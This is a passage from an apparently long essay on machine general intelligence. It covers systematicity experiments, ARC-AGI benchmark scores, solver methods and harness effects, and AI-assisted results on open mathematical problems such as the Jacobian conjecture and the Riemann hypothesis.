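Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that this misreads the challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that someone could build a systematic network, for instance by making it implement a conventional computer. They wanted a theory of why no mind understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and a successful training run does not explain that. The objection seems right about the 1988 argument, but it matters less for whether machines can reach general intelligence, because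 a machine that combines ideas reliably would be just as useful if nobody could explain why.

They also object that the network does not combine ideas reliably. They tested Lake and Baroni's most accurate version on 100 randomly generated instructions in the language that people had learned. It answered 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, but 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

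Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule for repeating a colour three times. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times from two to eight, the range in its training languages, though it became less accurate towards eight. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised with shorter and longer rules. This last failure is the most damaging, because a learner with the general rule "repeat x n times" would not have a gap at four.

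Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already argued that the method works only in a very narrow setting. Lake and Baroni had themselves warned that it would not extend to kinds of problem missing from training. That warning applies to some of the failures, such as repeating a colour nine times, but not to the main finding of Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*.

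Willkomm and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, which scored 95.2% on languages it had not seen. They noticed that only one of the 200 test languages contained a form of rule absent from training, so a high score mainly showed that the network could fit new words into familiar patterns. They then tested it on chains of two rules, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it. The chains were no longer than instructions in training, and the examples demonstrated both rules.

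The network correctly answered every instruction that used the reversing rule three times. When the middle rule was the order-preserving one, it was never right, and about 80% of its answers were the ones it would have given for three reversals. Yet when the researchers tested the inner and outer parts separately, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. A bigger network probably wouldn't have helped much, since doubling this one's width raised its score on the original test by only about two percentage points.

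Nobody has tested people on these chains, and people also made mistakes on the original instructions. But it would be surprising if people could solve both parts of a chain and always fail on the whole chain. The network seems to have learned patterns with places for new words, but not rules it could apply to one another's results in any order. This is still progress, because in 2017 it looked as though networks might be unable to use a new verb after seeing it once, and a change in training was enough to fix that.

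### Tests that do not spell out the answer

SCAN may also be too easy in one respect. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) point out in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that a SCAN command already specifies the actions and their order, so a network only has to translate it. In their puzzles, a network is given two 6 × 6 grids of digits and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, and a later move can partly undo an earlier one.

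Researchers trained seven transformers on 30 million puzzles. The largest, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of new puzzles generated in the ordinary way. On puzzles designed so that the moves interfered with one another, it solved 55.3% overall and 15.8% of the hardest third, most of which needed more moves than any training puzzle. When the researchers limited the interference, or gave the network every move except the last, it scored roughly as well as it had on ordinary puzzles.

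Network size made a large difference here. The smallest network, with about one million weights, solved 16.1% of the difficult puzzles, and each larger network solved more. So the experiment shows that finding a combination is harder than carrying one out, but it doesn't show that bigger networks can't overcome the difficulty.

### Large language models without special training

A language model gets a much broader version of Lake and Baroni's training without anyone designing it. Writers often introduce a term and then use it, and a model trained to predict the rest of the document has to learn how the term combines with other words. Goodale and Mascarenhas note the resemblance, but cite GPT-4's score of 58% as a reason to doubt that this training is enough.

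Lake and Baroni got that score in 2023, under the most favourable conditions they tried. When they asked the questions one at a time instead of all together, GPT-4 scored 39%. The drop to 14% when the examples were in random order is more revealing than the best score, since someone who had learned the rules would still know them after the examples were shuffled. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

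Later researchers continued to report problems. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) describes large language models as still struggling with systematic generalisation, citing studies from 2023 and 2025. Willkomm and colleagues cite findings that models become much less accurate when someone changes the symbols in a mathematics problem, and that they can answer the parts of a question correctly but not the whole.

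*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) also mentions the known weakness that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Despite the resemblance to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, the model may well understand both sentences, but in training it failed to draw an inference that would hold for any A and B. Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected a system that can make one inference to be able to make others of the same form, so the failure still counts against systematicity, though against a different part of it.

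Language models, however, write long working programs every day, and most programs define new names and then use them inside familiar constructions, often nested several levels deep. A model that could not do with a new function what SCAN required with "jump" would be nearly useless to programmers. Current models clearly can use new words in familiar patterns without being trained on invented languages for the purpose. But they have been trained on an enormous amount of code, so this doesn't show that they would do as well with an unfamiliar kind of rule.

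Current models can also write out intermediate steps, which Willkomm and colleagues' small network could not. That network would have solved most of its failed chains if something had split each chain in two and passed the first answer to the second part. A language model can do this by writing down the first answer and continuing from there. It can still split the problem in the wrong place or make a mistake along the way, so writing out steps makes combination more reliable but doesn't guarantee it.

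Whether wider practice can eventually replace a guarantee is partly a mathematical question. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews results showing that larger models with more data can generalise to new combinations of tasks if training covers enough of the possibilities, and others showing that coverage alone is not always sufficient. Most of this work concerns small, tightly controlled settings and does not directly address how reinforcement learning changes the way modern language models combine what they know.

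## The ARC puzzles: finding an unstated rule

Lake and Baroni could train their network on 100,000 practice languages because they all had the same few kinds of rule. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released a set of puzzles designed to make such preparation useless. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule, which the solver must work out from about three examples. Sceptics often cited the puzzles because machines did badly for years on them although people found them easy.

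In the accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. A developer can give a program skill by building in knowledge or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much practice it had. For a task that a system masters, the idea is roughly

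intelligence shown = difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience),

where "priors" means all the knowledge a system starts with, not only the probabilities in Bayes' rule. If two programs play a new board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first has shown more intelligence.

To compare people with machines on this definition, a test has to keep their priors and experience about equal. Chollet therefore wanted puzzles that assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have this knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The puzzles need no language or facts about the world.

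The match is still only rough. People have spent their whole lives looking at objects, whereas a language model usually receives the grid as rows of numbers. But the model may have been trained on thousands of pages about such puzzles.

### From examples to an answer

Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, followed by a test input with no output. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at the missing output, and every cell has to be right. Here is a small made-up puzzle on a black background:

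| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Three blue cells in an L, and one red cell | The L, now red |
| Example 2 | Four green cells in a square, and one yellow cell | The square, now yellow |
| Test | Three red cells in a row, and two orange cells side by side | ? |

A solver might go through these steps.

1. "Blue turns red" explains the first example but not the second, so the rule can't be about particular colours.
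2. "A single cell gives its colour to the other shape and disappears" explains both examples. But the test has no single cell.
3. "The smaller shape gives its colour to the larger one and disappears" also explains both examples, and it applies to the test. The answer is three orange cells in a row, where the red ones were.

The third rule is more abstract than the second because it leaves out how many cells the smaller shape has. The examples don't require this step, so the solver has to prefer "smaller" to "single". This preference is an inductive bias like the one Tenenbaum's model has for numbers.

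### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. In 2020 the first competition, on the website Kaggle, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20%. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop ran the first ARC Prize competition through a new foundation, and the best score reached 53.5%.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but the rules have more steps, and some depend on symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

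ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. Competition entries run offline on the private set. Companies' models receive the semi-private set over the internet, so its puzzles may have leaked. The table combines figures from both sets.

| Date | System | Test | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20 | – |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5 | – |
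| November 2025 | NVARC, best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0 | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31 | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 45 | $77.16 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2 | 54 | $30.57 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 89.2 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8 | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, best competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25 | – |

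TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the two higher costs for late 2025, and ARC Prize's results page gives the 2026 scores for Claude and GPT-6.2. That page also lists ten models or model families at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the earlier test can no longer separate the best models.

The competition result is in some ways more impressive than the companies' scores, because entries have no internet access and must run on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25%, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. A year earlier the winning score was 24.03%.

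### What raised the scores

The 2020 winner used a library of hand-written grid operations. It tried combinations of them until it found one that turned every example input into the right output. This works for short rules, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as rules get longer. With 100 operations, there are 100 million possible four-step programs.

A language model can instead write programs that are likely to work, and the solver runs each one on the examples and discards those that fail. If one attempt in twenty is right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a puzzle once will often misread it again. But checking still makes the solver fairly reliable even when most of the model's programs are wrong. Checking cannot detect a program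 that fits all the examples but fails on the test, such as one that looks for a single cell in the made-up puzzle.

The top-scoring competition entries in both 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training, in which the solver trains a neural network further on a puzzle's examples before answering. Three examples are very few, so teams create more by rotating and reflecting the grids, which gives eight versions of each, and by swapping colours, which gives many more. The training adjusts the network's weights to suit that one puzzle. NVARC, the 2025 winner, did this with a network of four billion weights that it had already trained on many artificial puzzles.

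The companies' models improved mainly through long reasoning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, and they made the first large gains on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. This reasoning can be very long. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. In the long transcripts, models propose a rule, test it on the examples, and try another if it fails.

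Chollet and colleagues regard all these methods as refinement loops, in which a solver makes a slightly better program or network, tests it, and repeats. Software outside the model can also run such a loop. The Decoder explains that Poetiq, a small AI company, has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, has the model fix any errors, and combines several independent runs. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost.

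*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that combined several of these ideas. Copies of an open-source language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another copy inspects the results and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four inexpensive graphics processors. If those twelve hours covered all 240 hidden puzzles, it averaged three minutes per puzzle, less than people take. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices rather than any single component.

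This history supports part of the sceptical argument. For five years, developers made language models larger and trained them on more text, but the models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely moved. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that even in March 2026, models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The sceptics were right that more data and bigger networks were not enough for models trained to predict text, but their claim does not hold for statistical learning in general, since reinforcement learning and test-time training are statistical methods too.

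A sceptic could fairly give part of the credit for the results of Poetiq's system and Frieder's to searching and checking, which are old ideas from outside machine learning, because in both systems a computer runs each program on the examples. This argument is weaker for a model that checks rules in its own written reasoning, because nobody programmed it to notice that a rule had failed.

### Small networks and a solver with no network

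Some researchers have asked how much a solver can learn from the puzzles alone, without any text. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a list of numbers that serves as working notes. In each round it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then updates the draft. With up to 16 rounds per puzzle, it solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

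CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It starts afresh on each puzzle and never sees any other. Training looks for the network that gives the shortest total description of the puzzle:

total length = bits to describe the network + bits to describe the grids, given the network.

In Bayesian terms, if a hypothesis with a description of L bits has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, then the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description is also the most probable one given the examples. A network that captures the rule needs a shorter description than one that stores every cell separately. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each with a home graphics card. It solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

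*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That score would have easily won the 2025 competition, though the 2025 entries were scored on different hidden puzzles.

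These networks weaken the claim that neural networks must absorb a large share of human writing before they can solve such puzzles. They are also much closer than language models to what Chollet wanted to measure, because they have so little experience. But they still do far worse than people on ARC-AGI-2, and their designers gave them some help, such as the grid symmetries built into CompressARC. Vakde thinks the puzzles remain an unsolved test of sample efficiency if you exclude language models and systems that train on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

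Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network, as a search for programs that best compress the examples. AlexNot keeps a population of programs, alters them, and retains the better ones. Hand-written detectors for things like objects guide the search. This is program induction, as in Bayesian program learning, and a person can read the resulting program.

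AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. NVARC cost more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three teams in the 2025 competition, which ranged from 12.64% to 24.03%. The comparison is loose because those teams faced private puzzles, while AlexNot's designers could look at the public ones. A combination of AlexNot and NVARC scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two solve partly different puzzles.

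Case and Danger do not want the field to abandon neural networks, and the 2026 results give little reason to, since systems built on language models passed 90% that year. AlexNot is clearer evidence that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need much less computation than the large models use on them.

### Games with no instructions

In the first two tests, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple video games in which the player must gather the evidence. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

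The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and they had to be nearly impossible to win with random moves. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and work differently.

Scores depend on action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs on a first encounter with a game. For each completed level,

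level score = (h ÷ a)²,

where a is the player's number of moves and h is the number used by a typical person among those who finished the level. If h is 10, a player who takes 20 moves scores 25% and one who takes 100 moves scores 1%. An uncompleted level scores zero, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

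A system that finished only the tutorial level of such a game, as efficiently as the typical person, would therefore score 6.7%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These models were mostly either failing levels that the designers had deliberately made easy or finishing them very slowly.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The typical person in the formula represents only those who completed the level. When OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) applied the formula to the testers' records on the public games, the average tester scored an estimated 48%. A model that scores 60% on the hidden games is therefore probably doing better than the average tester.

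### Why the early models failed

Because the games record every move, researchers can compare what a model did with what it wrote at the time. In May 2026 the foundation's staff did this for 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games (ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's researchers then looked at attempts by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July. They saw the model think for a long time before each move and make little progress, as the foundation had seen with GPT-5.5.

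OpenAI traced much of this to the harness, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves to the game. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

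The researchers changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much as before.

According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its scores use one standard method, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. It has since published results under two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long records.

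| Model | Date | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |

Most of the figures in the last three rows come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page. The page does not list the harness, but the figure is too high to be the standard score.

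### How much of the score belongs to the harness

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large change in about two months.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness contributes. A Duke University team wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the understanding behind the 97.1% score evidently came from the people who designed the harness. The foundation has also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people made.

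The provider adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. It lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and nobody would test a person by erasing their memory after every move. The adapter is therefore the more relevant test of whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar game. The standard harness is better for comparing companies and for finding models that write useful notes.

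Memory seems to have mattered more than lengthy reasoning. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. At "none", the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, so part of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model turned each game into a compact symbolic world model, a set of explicit logical rules for predicting what each move will do. One such rule might be that pushing a block onto a switch removes a wall. The model also invented a shorthand for keeping track of the situation. It used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

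Developers had already been building this approach into harnesses. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, by Sergey Rodionov, has the model write its theory of the game as a Python program, check it, and use it to plan. Another, by Ryan Brown, requires each proposed rule to reproduce everything that has happened so far before the model can make another move. They scored 99.0% and 99.9% on the public games, at costs of $400 and $654. These scores are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar games, since the designers could study the public ones. The novelty of GPT-6 Astra is that it used explicit rules without instructions from a harness.

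GPT-6 Astra was doing something close to what Gopnik calls top-down learning, which starts from hypotheses about what produces the data. The rules it wrote down may not show everything that determined its moves, but it could hardly have used so few moves without a fairly accurate theory of the game.

### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation itself doubts that high scores on the first two tests show as much as they seem to. Keeping the puzzles secret stops models from memorising the answers, but a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden puzzle is no longer really new. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it.

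Its published evidence is suggestive. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, using ARC's correct colour code, so its training data certainly included ARC material. But the public puzzles and their colours are all over the web, and a model could learn the code from ordinary web text without being trained on millions of artificial puzzles.

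On Chollet's definition, practice makes a score less impressive, though not worthless, because experience is in the denominator. The people in the tests had no such practice. The results of some smaller models also fit the foundation's worry. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. A harness that suits these models better might raise their ARC-AGI-3 scores. Still, they had learned to solve difficult grid puzzles without getting much better at unfamiliar games.

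This objection is weaker against the best models, which do well on both tests. The hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones, so practice on imitations of the public games should help less, though it may still help somewhat. Developers have known the format of ARC-AGI-3 since before its launch, and they don't publish enough about their training to show how many similar games their models have played.

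### The price of a solution

Action efficiency counts only moves. A model can write thousands of words between two moves without lowering its score, and a person can think for as long as the session allows. GPT-6 Astra cost more per game than the human testers. Its run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $18 to $21 for a solved game.

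By this measure people were still more than 15 times as efficient in September 2026. The comparison excludes the cost of the testing centre and the much larger cost of training the model. But prices for the same performance have been falling, and better play can also be cheaper. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost less at maximum effort ($26,098) than at medium effort ($48,090) because it needed far fewer moves.

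In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 had become mostly an engineering problem, but that matching human efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. They were right about accuracy. Whether they were right about efficiency depends on whether one counts only the computing used to solve each puzzle or also the training. The 2026 competition systems solved most of the puzzles on cheap hardware in a few minutes each, so computing cost per puzzle is no longer much of an obstacle. But each system still needed far more training than any person does.

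### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can also reach the correct grid through a rule the designer did not intend. Suppose a model receives the made-up puzzle above as numbers, with blue as 1, red as 2, green as 3, yellow as 4 and orange as 7. In both examples, the shape that disappears has the higher number. The model could conclude that the shape with the lower number takes on the higher number and the other shape disappears. This rule also gives the right answer to the test, although it has nothing to do with size. It would fail if the larger shape had the higher number.

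Melanie Mitchell's group studied this problem in 2025 with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles that each depend on one basic idea, such as "inside" or "above". They asked people and models for the rule as well as the answer, and judged whether the rule used the puzzle's basic idea. When the grids came as text, the best models, including o3, answered correctly about as often as people, but their rules relied on superficial features considerably more often than people's did. When the grids came as images, the models answered correctly much less often, though they still found many of the right rules and failed to apply them.

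So accuracy overstated the models' ability to abstract in one format and understated it in the other. The study relied on the rules that people and models stated, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, so it can't show how often current ones take such shortcuts.

A wrong rule is somewhat less likely to succeed by accident in ARC-AGI-3. A grid puzzle requires only one or two outputs, which a wrong rule may happen to produce. A game tests the player's theory with every move, and later levels combine earlier mechanics in new ways. A player who thought that colour numbers mattered, when size did, would soon waste moves or get stuck. The near-perfect scores on the hidden games are therefore better evidence that the solver found the intended rules than the same scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be.

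### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. Its organisers want to test what they call the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea. In all three existing tests, a designer chose the rule in advance and the solver had to recover it. This made the tests easy to mark, because a program could compare the answer with the designer's or count the moves to a known goal. A test of invention will need some way to recognise a good idea that its designers had not thought of.

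## Open mathematical problems: solving them and forming new concepts

Unlike an ARC puzzle, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer, so a model that solves one can't be repeating a solution from its training data, unless the solution had already appeared in an obscure paper. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. A proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, verifies that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

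Some open problems can be solved with existing tools. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős didn't know would solve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of hard ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", in some cases because someone had found an old solution. Other problems have led mathematicians to form a new concept that groups together cases nobody had thought of as the same kind of thing.

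### What Galois added to Abel's answer

Since the 16th century, mathematicians have had formulas that solve any equation of degree two, three or four using arithmetic and roots. For almost 300 years they looked for a similar formula for degree five. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that there isn't one. The proof settled the question but didn't explain why some equations of degree five can still be solved with roots. For example, the fifth root of 2 is a solution of x⁵ − 2 = 0, but no combination of roots solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0.

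Évariste Galois, who died in 1832 aged 20, explained the difference by asking which shuffles of an equation's solutions preserve every relation between them that uses only rational numbers. The solutions of x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Because (√2)² = 2, √2 can't trade places with √3. It can trade places with −√2, and √3 can with −√3, so 4 of the 24 possible shuffles are allowed. For x⁵ − 2 = 0, 20 of the 120 shuffles are allowed, and for x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 all 120 are. Galois called the collection of allowed shuffles a group. He showed that an equation can be solved using roots exactly when its group breaks down into a series of simple steps. The group of all 120 shuffles doesn't break down this way, so x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 can't be solved using roots.

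Later mathematicians found groups in the rotations of a cube, the symmetries of crystals and the addition of hours on a clock. In each case one can combine any two operations and undo any one of them, and the concept of a group leaves out everything else. Abel had used some facts about shuffling solutions, but he didn't need this concept to answer the famous question. So a machine could also solve a famous problem without forming a new concept.

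### The counterexamples of May and July

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. So for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n¹⁺ᵟ such pairs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, counts this among the significant contributions that AI systems have made autonomously.

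The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. An example is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

Another polynomial map, (u − v², v), recovers the input from the output (u, v). The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For this F it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

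On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from the announcement, reports that he found the map using the model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map also disproves the conjecture for more than three variables, since one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged.

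In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that the counterexample, a polynomial map, is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something must have guided the search, but we can't tell what from the map alone. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to work backward from the answer. They found that simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them. After the machine had solved the problem, people were still looking for a concept that might explain the example.

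### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the spacing of the prime numbers. A known formula estimates how many primes are below x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error never grows much faster than √x.

OpenAI's models first proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that one of these papers proves that the error in estimating the number of primes below x is at most about x^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error there to about 100 trillion, while the full hypothesis limits it to about 100 million.

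Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model, have proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. Alpöge announced the result on 20 November, and they released the proof in Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. By 21 November he had compiled every file and run the proof through two independently written checkers without finding an error.

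Alpöge's statement gives some idea of how the work was divided. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s for a simpler number system, where mathematicians already knew that a version of the hypothesis was true. Stepanov wanted to show that a certain set of points was not too large. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of those points, and not just once but m times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so

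number of points × m ≤ d.

If the degree is 1,000 and every zero repeats 10 times, there are at most 100 points. Mathematicians use derivatives to make zeros repeat, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody could simply copy the argument for ordinary primes.

Alpöge writes that he had them combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, then steered them to the right analogous situation in the real one. The ideas led them to consider theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed chaining theta lifts together so that each link would play the role of one repetition of a zero. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge says there were tens of moments like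 this, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, but it is more informative than the proof alone would be. A person chose the problem, the starting ideas and the analogy, and the model supplied the main construction and much of what followed. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of that is due to skill rather than access to better models and more computing power. The October results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's comparison of Alpöge's months of work with Claude to OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt.

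People then had to find out what the proof contains. According to Torres, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide. By 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but didn't yet prove them. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. Alpöge himself expects massive simplifications.

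### Counting the solved problems

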